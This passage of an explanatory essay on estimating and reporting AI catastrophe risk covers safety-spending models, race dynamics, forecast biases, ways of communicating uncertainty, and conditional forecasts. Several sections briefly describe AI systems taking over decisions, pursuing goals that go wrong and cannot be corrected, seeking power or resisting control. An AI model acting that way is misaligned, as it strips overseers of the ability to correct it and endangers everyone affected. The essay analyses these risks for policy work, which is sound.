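Jones also ran 10 million simulations that varied the risk from 0% to 2%, along with several other inputs. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, and in a third of the simulations it was zero. But an uncertain society shouldn't necessarily spend 8.1%, because the best policy in each simulation assumes people know the true values. If only the size of the risk were uncertain, its average of 1% would still justify spending 15.8% of GDP, because the expected payoff changes linearly with the risk.

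In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner ask how large a risk of immediate extinction a benevolent planner would accept in return for much faster economic growth. Their answer depends heavily on the planner's risk aversion, which in their model also measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If AI raised growth from 1.75% to 30% a year, and the planner discounted the future at 3% a year, a planner with a risk-aversion coefficient of 1 would accept a 45% risk. With a coefficient of 1.5, which they consider more realistic, the planner would accept only 0.28%, and with a coefficient of 2, about 0.001%. When the coefficient is above 1, the benefit from consumption has an upper limit, so even enormous wealth can't make up for much risk of extinction.

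AI researchers' median and mean estimates, 5% and 16.2%, both lie between 0.28% and 45%. Anyone who used this model to decide whether to build such AI would reach the same answer with either estimate, but the opposite answer if they changed the coefficient from 1 to 1.5. The p(doom) that people argue over may therefore matter less than the coefficient.

Other assumptions can make a high risk acceptable again. In slides on a similar model, Jones (2025) reports that the acceptable risk falls from 33% to 2% or less as risk aversion rises. But if AI would also halve death rates, even very risk-averse people would accept a risk of about 25%, because it doesn't matter to them whether they die of cancer or AI. Bostrom (2026), who considers only the interests of people already alive, concludes that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting. He compares developing superintelligence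 to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

Growiec and Prettner also calculate how much consumption the planner would give up to eliminate the risk completely, using the lower risk aversion of 1. The planner would give up 94% every year if there were a 10% chance of immediate extinction and, if people survived that, a 10% chance of extinction 50 years later. If both chances were 1%, the figure would be 25%. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety, whichever expert is right. It seems plausible that more spending is worthwhile, but the percentages are for eliminating the risk completely, which nobody yet knows how to do.

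The timing of spending also matters. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) estimates how much of their capital funders concerned with AI risk should spend each year until 2030. The results are approximate and depend on the median date for AGI and on how hard it is to make AGI safe.

| Difficulty | AGI median 2030 | AGI median 2040 | AGI median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
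| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

In Cook and Corlouer's model, moving the median date from 2030 to 2040 cuts the best spending rate by more than three quarters when the problem is hard. They assume that the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then steeply, then slowly again. If the steep part is far off and there is time to reach it, saving and investing the money can be better than spending it now.

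A funder can learn something useful from the table without knowing the exact date. Cook and Corlouer estimated that actual spending in 2022 was at most 3% of capital, which is below every figure in the table, so they recommended spending faster in every case. A commenter on *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* thought the model's 2% yearly discount for other catastrophes was far too high, and found it very counterintuitive that an alternative version delayed the most intense work until after the most likely date for AGI.

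All these calculations also need an estimate of how well safety work reduces the risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models the case where the productivity of safety research is unknown. If research turns out to be less productive than expected, a government that has capped the risk must wait longer for advanced AI, while one that has fixed the date must accept more risk.

### Warnings that undo themselves

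A forecast can become wrong because people act on it. In Jones's model, a society that takes a 1% risk seriously spends enough to reduce it to 0.67%. The 1% estimate was correct for a society that did nothing, but anyone who later compared it with the risk people actually faced would think it was 50% too high.

Sometimes no single published number can be right, because the forecast itself changes policy. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 16% if a government does nothing and 8% if it acts, and it will act only if the official forecast is 10% or more. Publishing 16% would lead the government to act, lowering the risk to 8%, while publishing 8% would leave the risk at 16%. Any other number would also be wrong. The forecasters can be accurate only by publishing both figures and saying which policy each assumes.

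Such an error would be hard to detect afterwards. The catastrophe would be more likely not to happen whether the risk was 16% or 8%, so its absence would be weak evidence of whether the warning had been exaggerated or had worked.

There is a little evidence that forecasters take precautions into account. Three participants in the adversarial collaboration lowered their estimates because of how people had reacted to AI since GPT-4. They expected the reaction to reduce the danger, but their lower estimates don't show whether it did.

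Growiec and Prettner discuss earlier models in which people put more effort into safety as they notice the danger growing, so the risk first rises and then falls. Those models assume people notice in time and can coordinate. In Growiec and Prettner's own model, an AI that has taken control with its values already fixed may ignore the growing danger, in which case a warning has no effect.

### Short timelines and racing

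Forecasts can also be self-fulfilling. If developers believe that AGI is close and that the first to build it will gain an enormous advantage, they may skip safety work to get there first. Their belief in short timelines would then bring AGI forward and make it more dangerous.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model a simple version of such a race in *Racing to the Precipice*. Each team has a randomly drawn capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI doesn't cause a disaster. Each team's enmity towards the others ranges from 0, if it doesn't mind who wins, to 1, if it thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

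When two fully hostile teams have capabilities that vary between 0 and 1, and neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, both choose a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. If the two teams are only half as hostile, they take every precaution and the chance is zero. But if both teams know each other's capabilities and their own, the chance with two fully hostile teams rises to 67%, because a team with a rival close behind has a strong reason to cut corners.

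So a forecast might increase the danger by revealing that a rival is close. That goes beyond the model, which shows how enmity, information and the number of teams affect safety. The model includes no arrival date, so it doesn't show that short timelines cause racing.

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) did include the length of the race. In its model, developers who ignore safety move faster but risk a setback that wipes out their winnings, and developers tend to copy whichever strategy earns the most. In a short race, the final prize matters much more than the income earned along the way. If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, everyone would be better off with safe development once the probability of a setback exceeds 33%, but safe strategies spread only when it exceeds 78%. At a probability of 60%, unsafe strategies therefore take over a short race, but safe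 ones take over a long race, where regular income matters more than the prize.

This is the clearest theoretical link between timelines and safety, but Han and colleagues varied the actual length of the race, not how long developers believed it would be. A false belief that the race will end soon would probably encourage the same behaviour, but they didn't model that.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested part of this theory on 338 people playing in pairs. In each round, a player could advance one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely. Unsafe moves also earned more immediately, but each one added to the chance of a setback if the player won or tied. The maximum chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the player's group.

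Players facing a maximum of 90% chose the unsafe option about as often as those facing 60%. Their willingness to take risks in a separate test didn't predict their choices either. Players were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had, and those behind tended to take more risks than those ahead. Fernández Domingos and Han hadn't planned these last two analyses, and the effect of being ahead was statistically significant in only one of their two fullest models.

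If AI companies behave like these players, reassuring them about their rivals may do more to make them careful than raising an already high p(doom). But companies may well behave differently, because the players risked only their own winnings, not everybody's lives. The experiment also didn't vary how soon players expected the race to end, so it doesn't test whether short timelines make people less careful.

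Outside models and laboratory experiments, the evidence is mostly anecdotal. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) reports that people have called for racing and for giving safety a lower priority partly because they believe AGI will arrive within ten years. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) cites AI labs that closed safety teams as a sign that fear of being overtaken is eroding safety. But companies close teams for many reasons, and there is no comparison with similar companies that expected AGI later. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed worse. If so, publishing a high p(doom) might not stop them from racing.

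Short timelines can also encourage caution. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats AGI before 2030 as plausible and concludes that developers need safety measures they could put in place at any time. The same forecast could lead one company to rush and another to prepare, and nobody has measured which reaction is more common.

### Which way forecasts have erred

If past forecasts have mostly been wrong in one direction, it would make sense to adjust current ones. Forecasters have underestimated AI capabilities more often than they have overestimated them. The Forecasting Research Institute's review of resolved XPT questions found that both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI progress. For example, AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, but the median superforecaster had expected this in 2035 and the median expert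 in 2030.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed a survey in which 421 people predicted how 2025 would turn out. The respondents had much shorter timelines than most AI researchers, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| What they predicted for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on very hard mathematics problems (FrontierMath) | 40% | 40.7% |
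| Score on fixing real software problems (SWE-bench Verified) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Score on simple computer tasks (OSWorld) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Score on cybersecurity challenges (Cybench) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Even these enthusiasts underestimated revenue by almost half, and of the four test scores in the table, they were too low on two and too high on only one. OpenAI also raised its risk rating from "medium" to "high" for its models' potential to help people create biological or similar weapons, a change the enthusiasts had given only a 30% chance.

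They overestimated public concern, which matters for warnings meant to prevent the harm they describe. Someone who expects the public to become alarmed and demand precautions will tend to give a lower p(doom) than someone who doesn't. If the alarm comes late, the lower figure will have been too optimistic.

It is tempting to conclude that estimates of catastrophe are too low as well. Faster progress does make an early catastrophe more likely if nothing else changes, but p(doom) also depends on whether AI escapes control and whether its goals turn out to be dangerous. Growiec and Prettner separate these steps. In their scheme, the probability of doom is

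p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄,

where p₁ is the chance that transformative AI arrives, p₂ that it then takes over important decisions, p₃ that its goals are wrong from the start, and p₄ that initially good goals later go wrong and can't be corrected.

If all four probabilities are 50%, p(doom) is about 19%. Someone who learned from recent progress that transformative AI was certain to arrive would raise p₁ to 100%, doubling p(doom) to 37.5%. To illustrate the superforecasters' 0.38%, Growiec and Prettner use 20% for p₁ and 10% for each of the others. Raising p₁ to 100% then gives 1.9%, which is five times as high but still far below the 20% or so that concerned experts give. So even a large error about the speed of AI may explain only part of the disagreement about risk.

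Short-run accuracy hasn't shown which side is right about the rest. Accuracy on the XPT's short-run questions was unrelated to beliefs about existential risk, and Epoch AI found much the same for timelines. People who expected machines to outperform humans by 2030 predicted 2025 about as accurately as those who expected it later. The later group scored slightly better, but the difference could easily have been luck.

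Epoch AI suggests that two forecasters can expect the same test scores but disagree about what they mean. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who has argued for timelines of several decades, disagree mainly about how well progress on benchmarks predicts full automation, so a correct forecast of next year's scores is no evidence for either view. Questions about whether AI systems resist control, or whether companies keep expensive safety promises, would be more relevant to p(doom), though even the best cruxes in the adversarial collaboration were weak.

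### Selection, anchoring and deference

A group can give a biased average even if nobody in it makes a mistake, because people's beliefs can affect whether they join. The mean of the ten-expert panel is 16.4%. If each expert's chance of taking a job in AI safety were proportional to their p(doom), the expected p(doom) of someone who took one would be the sum of the squared answers divided by the sum of the answers, which is 48.6%. Surveying only the people in AI safety would then roughly triple the estimate without any new evidence about AI.

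This selection effect may have raised the safety leaders' 25% estimate. It may also have made their AGI dates earlier, because people who think AGI is far off have less reason to make a career of preventing it from causing a catastrophe. But people in the field have also spent longer studying the problem, so their higher estimate could reflect selection, knowledge or both. Subtracting a fixed amount for selection would be as arbitrary as ignoring it.

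Anchoring means staying too close to a number seen earlier. Forecasters of 2025 AI revenue were told that the current figure was $4.7 billion, but that total used an OpenAI figure that was several months old. The true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. A forecaster who expected revenue to triple would have answered $14.1 billion from the old figure and $19.2 billion from the new one. Both are well below the actual $30.4 billion, so Epoch AI concludes that the outdated starting point explains only part of the error. The same check isn't possible for p(doom), because it has no true starting figure.

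Incentives can push risk estimates down as well as up. Growiec and Prettner cite a warning that Metaculus forecasts are probably too optimistic about human survival, because forecasters who predict survival lose nothing if they are wrong and everyone dies. In March 2026, Metaculus users put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, with AI contributing about 3 percentage points.

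When survey respondents defer to others, as when a well-known thinker's guess spreads through a small community, their answers add no evidence. If the errors in n people's estimates have a pairwise correlation of r, the average of those estimates is only as reliable as the average of n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r) independent estimates. For 59 people, that is about nine independent estimates if the correlation is 0.1 and about two if it is 0.5. At 0.5, surveying a thousand more people of the same kind would barely change the number.

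## Other ways to report what experts believe

Most alternatives to a single number take more effort, either from readers, who have to take in a range, or from experts, who have to answer several questions instead of one. The effort is worthwhile if it preserves information that a decision depends on. The easiest change is to reword the headline.

### Two dates and a range

Adamczewski drafted three summaries of ESPAI's timeline results, for writers with different amounts of space. In the longest, the median expert thinks that automating all tasks or occupations is 20% likely to be feasible by 2048 and 80% likely by 2103. The middle half of experts put the chance between 1% and 60% for 2048, and between 25% and 100% for 2103. A shorter version keeps only the two dates and the median expert's probabilities. The shortest reads that full automation is "most likely to become feasible between 2048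 and 2103".

The gap between the dates shows how uncertain the pooled forecast is, and the ranges show how much experts disagree. Adamczewski is more confident in showing the range of answers than in any other change he made to the survey's analysis. He concedes that even the long version simplifies, because no expert answered a question about 2048 or 2103.

The shortest version leaves out too much. It uses "most likely" to mean a 60% chance, and it omits the 20% chance of arrival before 2048, which is the part of the forecast that matters most for emergency plans. It also omits the disagreement among experts.

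The same approach works for p(doom). The ten-expert panel has a median of 5%, and the middle half of its answers run from about 1% to 20%. But that range excludes the experts at 50% and 70%, who account for most of the 16.4% mean, and the value of the safety programme depended on the mean. A writer could give the mean, median and range in one sentence: "Ten experts gave an average of 16% and a median of 5%, with the middle half between about 1% and 20%."

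### How people react to ranges

Scientists and journalists often leave out uncertainty because they fear that admitting it will make people trust them less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested whether it does, in four online experiments with 4,249 people and another on the BBC News website with 1,531. In the first experiment, people read a figure, such as the number of unemployed people in Britain. Some saw only the figure, some also saw a numerical range, and some were also told in words that the figure was uncertain and could be somewhat higher or lower.

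On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.52 for the figure alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the sentence. When van der Bles and colleagues combined the four online experiments, the range lowered trust in the number slightly, and the sentence lowered it more than three times as much. Even when the range was very wide, trust changed little. Readers who saw that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, with a range from 17,000 to 215,000, trusted the number about as much as readers who saw no range.

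Adding the word "estimated" did not change how certain a number seemed to people, so "experts estimate a 5% risk" probably conveys no more uncertainty than "experts see a 5% risk". People's attitudes to immigration affected how much they trusted migration figures, but not how they reacted to the uncertainty in them. This is encouraging for a subject as divisive as AI.

Much the same seems to be true of forecasts. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, found a similar pattern among 10,519 people in 12 countries who read about current Covid-19 statistics. They then showed some British adults a forecast of 591 deaths a day for the coming week. Adding a range of 371 to 1,081 did not significantly reduce trust in the forecast, but adding a vague caveat did. A journalist who writes "5%, but this is very uncertain"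 therefore tells readers less than one who gives a range, and may also lose more of their trust.

*Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a 2019 review, describes studies in which 25% to 49% of people took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

The ranges in these experiments mostly described uncertainty about one estimate, whereas ranges of p(doom) mostly describe disagreement between experts, which people like less. In *Conflictive Uncertainty* (Zhu, Shou and colleagues, 2025), 100 adults read what two bloggers said about matters such as whether a medicine works. Participants rated the bloggers' credibility at 41 out of 100 when both gave a 30% to 70% chance, but at 24 when one said 30% and the other 70%. In a second experiment, disagreement also lowered doctors' credibility ratings, but doctors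 who disagreed still scored higher than politicians who agreed.

Gretton and Mastroianni (2025), in *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, find much the same in research on health messages, where numerical ranges are mostly harmless but disagreement often reduces trust. Writing that "experts put the risk between 1% and 20%", as if they all held the same broad view, could protect AI experts' reputations, but it would misrepresent them and hide their disagreement, which is a good reason to investigate who is right.

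Sounding certain can also reduce trust later. Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022), in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, showed people either a confident or an uncertain announcement about a Covid-19 vaccine. The groups trusted the government's representative equally at first, but after they read conflicting information, trust fell further among those who had seen the confident announcement. ESPAI's date for automating every task moved by 13 years between two surveys, so anyone who quotes such a date without a range will probably have to explain a revision.

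Reading about uncertainty may also change what people do. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults’ Understanding* (2025) reported trials in which people said they were less likely to wear glasses as protection against Covid-19 if they had read how uncertain the evidence was. That is a reasonable response to doubts about whether a precaution works, but doubts about the size of a danger could make people more cautious. None of these experiments used estimates of extinction risk or asked officials to make a decision, so we don't know how a minister would respond to a range of 1% to 60%.

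### Evidence for and evidence against

A more ambitious proposal is to stop treating probability as the only measure of what an expert believes. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, argues that a probability does not distinguish uncertainty due to randomness from uncertainty due to ignorance, and that ignorance is the larger source for AI. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published the proposal in May 2026.

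Suppose you have seen three faces of a six-sided die. One has a star, two are blank, and you know nothing about the other three. The chance of rolling a star is at least one in six (17%) and at most four in six (67%). If you guess from the faces you have seen, your estimate would be one in three (33%).

Lohn would have experts divide 100% between certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N) and ignorance (I). The result is a triplet, [C, N, I], which for the die is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Two measures follow from it:

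- Belief = C, the strength of the evidence for the event.
- Plausibility = C + I = 1 − N, which is what remains after subtracting the evidence against it.

The gap between them is the expert's ignorance. With no ignorance, Belief and Plausibility are equal, and both are the same as the probability.

Lohn converts a triplet into a probability using p = C ÷ (C + N). An expert with the triplet [0.25, 0.75, 0] has a p(doom) of 0.25 ÷ 1, or 25%. So does an expert with [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], because 0.001 ÷ 0.004 is also 25%. But Plausibility is 25% for the first triplet and 99.7% for the second. The first expert claims to know everything relevant and thinks catastrophe fairly unlikely, while the second has almost no evidence either way. An official deciding whether to fund more research would want to know which of these views the 25% represents.

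Lohn also shows that the sceptical and concerned groups in the adversarial collaboration could have had equal Belief in catastrophe. A sceptic with [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] has a p(doom) of 0.1%, and a concerned participant with [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] has a p(doom) of 25%. They would agree on how strong the case for catastrophe is, and disagree only on how strong the case against it is and how much they don't know. Lohn presents this as a mathematical possibility, but thinks the two groups' reasons suggest different levels of Belief.

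The conversion to a probability is the weakest part of the proposal. It assumes that what the expert doesn't know would divide in the same proportions as what they do know. For [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], that means extrapolating from 0.4% of the total to the other 99.6%. If C rose from 0.001 to 0.003, p(doom) would double to 50%, although the expert would still know almost nothing. For an expert with no evidence at all, p(doom) would be 0 ÷ 0, which is undefined.

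Splitting the ignorance evenly gives a p(doom) of 49.9%, which is half of 0.996, or 0.498, plus the 0.001. The expert with [0.25, 0.75, 0] has no ignorance to split and stays at 25%, so the two experts no longer have the same p(doom). Lohn writes in a footnote that ignorance is in effect a prior of 0.5, which fits an answer near 50% better than one of 25%.

An even split is also arbitrary, because it gives about 50% only when the question has two possible answers. If the same expert considered extinction, permanent disempowerment and neither as three separate outcomes, an even split would put the chance of a catastrophe near 67%. A triplet that is almost all ignorance doesn't determine a probability. An official deciding whether to fund the safety programme, which is worth funding if the risk is above 10%, would know only that the risk is between 0.1% and 99.7%. The official would need a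 further rule, such as the worst-case rule that some ambiguity-averse people favour.

### Two experts, two rules

Combining triplets raises more problems. Lohn imagines one expert who is 15% certain of a catastrophe and another who is 20% certain. The combined result depends on what the remaining 85% and 80% mean.

If the rest is ignorance, the chance that both experts lack evidence for catastrophe is 0.85 × 0.80, or 68%, so their combined Belief is 32%. Their combined Plausibility is then 100%, because neither has any evidence against catastrophe.

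If the experts assign the rest of their belief to no catastrophe, they partly contradict each other. Multiplying their figures gives 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 for agreement on catastrophe and 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68 for agreement on no catastrophe. The conflict is 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.29. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, giving [0.03, 0.68, 0.29]. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and divides the other figures by 0.71 so they add up to one, giving [0.042, 0.958, 0].

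An analyst who considers each expert only 30% reliable can multiply both kinds of certainty by 0.3 and count the remaining 0.7 as ignorance. This gives the triplets [0.045, 0.255, 0.7] and [0.06, 0.24, 0.7].

| What the remaining 85% and 80% mean | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 3% | 32% |
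| Certainty of no catastrophe, from experts who are 30% reliable | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, from experts who are 30% reliable | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |

Two fairly similar answers can therefore produce a Belief anywhere from 3% to 32%. The 4.2% is lower than either expert's figure because Dempster's rule treats the experts as independent sources of evidence, and both lean against catastrophe. This effect grows with the number of experts. If ten experts each assigned 20% to catastrophe and 80% to no catastrophe, Dempster's rule would put the risk at about one in a million. If they assigned the 80% to ignorance instead, their combined Belief in catastrophe would be 89%.

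AI experts mostly read the same research, so neither result would be sensible. For experts who have judged the same evidence, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which would leave ten identical answers unchanged. With no ignorance, logarithmic pooling is the same as taking the geometric mean of odds.

Lohn concedes that having several rules with "strange and varied outcomes" is an important shortcoming. In a famous example from the mathematician Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and another is 99% sure that it is concussion, but each allows a 1% chance of a brain tumour. Combining their opinions with Dempster's rule makes a tumour certain, because it is the only diagnosis both doctors consider possible.

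Lohn also accepts that experts would still be putting numbers on something unknowable, and might do so less accurately than now because they have had more practice with probabilities. The main aim is clearer communication, which may not require the arithmetic. Lohn wants officials to keep asking for a probability, but also to ask how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one. Even answers in plain words would help an official distinguish a 25% estimate based on evidence from one based on ignorance.

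### Forecasts with a condition attached

A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event assuming another happens. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) used such forecasts in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* to study whether AI could help people cause epidemics. They asked 46 specialists in biosecurity and biology and 22 top generalist forecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarizes the specialists' answers.

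| What the specialists assumed | Median yearly risk |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with two safeguards in place | 0.4% |

The safeguards were measures to stop users getting round AI models' restrictions, and a law requiring companies that make genetic material to screen customers and orders. In the influenza scenario, they lower the risk by 0.85 percentage points. Since the epidemic would kill at least 100,000 people, that avoids at least 850 expected deaths a year. An official can compare that reduction with the safeguards' cost, but couldn't work out the reduction from the 0.3% figure alone.

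Conditional forecasts can also stay useful when events happen sooner than forecasters expected. Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. Anyone relying on the 0.3% would have had to guess how far to raise it, while a reader of the table could use its estimate of roughly 1.5%. That estimate is still only a prediction of how the specialists would change their minds, and people may react differently when the event happens.

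Researchers can test some of these forecasts fairly soon. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted the result of a randomised trial of whether language models help people do laboratory work. Superforecasters were more accurate than specialists in biosecurity or virology. The forecasters also predicted that if a future trial found a fivefold improvement, the chance of a large human-caused outbreak would double. Their estimates of that risk converged after they saw the trial's results and each other's forecasts, although some people may have copied the group. In the XPT, estimates barely converged after four months of argument.

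Choosing conditions that matter is the hard part. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 AI and existential risk experts and three superforecasters about events that would change their estimates of extinction risk. They turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then said how likely each event was and how much it would change their own estimates. Among questions due to be settled by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting websites.

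The most informative question overall was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths without prompting an effective response. It scored about 6% of the maximum, compared with 0.3% for the best of the popular questions. So even careful interviews produced questions that would settle little. McCaslin and colleagues also acknowledge that the method takes a lot of work and that their sample was small.

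A condition that matters to one person may not matter to another. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the concerned group learned most from questions about alignment, while the sceptics learned most from questions about lethal technologies and AI systems visibly seeking power. *All forecasting is conditional forecasting* goes further and argues that people who disagree often see the world differently, so a shared list of conditions may not fit how either side thinks. It suggests that one person lay out a model and others put their own probabilities into it.

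### What a measure would change

Experts can also estimate the risk on the condition that a particular policy is adopted, but these estimates are easy to misread. Suppose AI is equally likely to be easy or hard to control, and strict rules would halve the risk in either case.

| | Risk without rules | Risk with rules | Chance that governments adopt rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is easy to control | 2% | 1% | 10% |
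| AI is hard to control | 40% | 20% | 90% |

A forecaster who believes all this should put the risk at 18.1% if governments adopt the rules and 5.8% if they don't. The rules seem to triple the risk, because governments mostly adopt them when AI is already dangerous. An official who compared the two forecasts might reject a measure that every expert thought would work.

The remedy is to ask how much the measure itself would change the risk if everything else stayed the same. In this example, adopting the rules in both cases would lower the overall risk from 21% to 10.5%. Williams and colleagues came close to this when they asked specialists to assume a particular AI capability and then estimate the risk with and without safeguards.

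Sarma and colleagues make a similar recommendation for timelines. They want forecasters to estimate how dates and capabilities would change under different investment, strategic or diplomatic choices, since officials have tended to ignore forecasts that don't show how their decisions affect the outcome. This takes more work than asking for one p(doom), because each measure needs its own question. The answers are still guesses, and an expert who favours a measure may exaggerate its effect.

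Some people in AI safety would rather ask each other what minimum policy would prevent extinction than ask for a p(doom). The answers can quickly reveal differences between people who give the same p(doom). But the question treats safety as all or nothing, when most policies only reduce the risk, and it doesn't specify who would carry out the policy. An official choosing between two affordable measures would learn more from asking what each would achieve.

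### Plans that suit several futures

Planners can also start from the options instead of the forecast. In robust decision making, analysts test each plan against many possible futures to find out where it fails, then look for a plan that does tolerably well in most of them.

In a simple case, the funder divides 100 units between measures for early and late AI. Each kind of measure is worth the square root of the spending on it, so the most the funder could achieve in either future is 10. A plan's "regret" in each future is how far it falls short of 10.

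| Units for early measures | Value if AI comes early | Value if AI comes late | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.4 | 9.7 | 7.6 |
| 50 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 2.9 |
| 94 | 9.7 | 2.4 | 7.6 |

The even split has the smallest worst-case regret, and identifying it requires no probabilities. But if the forecast is right and the chance of early AI is 20%, the even split achieves about 14% less on average than spending 6 units on early measures.

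Probabilities still matter when planners choose which scenarios to test their plans against. Sarma and colleagues recommend preparing for scenarios that are plausible, consequential and challenging, just as defence planners prepare for a conflict over Taiwan even if they consider it unlikely. But judging a scenario plausible means roughly estimating its probability. Cautious plans will look best if planners list only disasters, but not if they list only harmless scenarios.

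The method is better used to find which judgement the choice depends on. Spending 6 units on early measures beats the even split only if the chance of early AI is below about 36%. An expert who puts that chance at 5% and one who puts it at 30% would still make the same choice between these two plans.

Sarma and colleagues also want officials to set triggers in advance for reconsidering their plans. For example, if AI systems could complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, or if they automated more than half of AI research, planners would have to revise assumptions based on long timelines. Sarma and colleagues would tie each policy to the evidence most relevant to it, so security measures would depend on AI's capabilities, and help for workers would depend on changes in employment. Triggers let a government postpone some costly decisions without ignoring the danger, but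 only work if there is still time to act once they are met. Sarma and colleagues warn that if AGI arrives within one to four years, as some credible forecasters expect, events could overtake much of this preparation.

### The case for a headline number

Adamczewski supports giving more than one number, but he also wants a clear headline result, which is partly why he merged the answers about tasks and occupations. If researchers don't publish a headline result, others can write their own.

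A standard number also allows comparisons, such as tracking ESPAI's medians over time. Tracking changes in 2,000 triplets, or in answers about policies that differ from one survey to the next, would be much harder.

The strongest argument for a single number is that people can hold forecasters to it. If one forecaster gives an event a 70% chance and another gives it 20%, the outcome shows which forecast was closer, and a long series of outcomes shows whom to trust. Someone who says "between 1% and 60%" is harder to score, because the scorer first has to pick a figure from the range. An expert whose Belief is 0.1% and whose Plausibility is 99.7% has committed to almost nothing.

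But nobody can score a p(doom) for 2100 any time soon, so this argument applies better to nearer events. In Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), the public can forecast four of the most informative early signs from the expert interviews, and the risk of near-extinction given each one. Forecasts of these signs can be scored long before 2100, though a good record on them would be only indirect evidence about extinction.

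A publisher can release the individual answers along with the headline number, so that readers don't have to rely on it. Adamczewski's code and the survey data are public, so a ministry analyst who needs the average chance of full automation by 2035 can calculate it instead of inferring it from the headline year, 2047.
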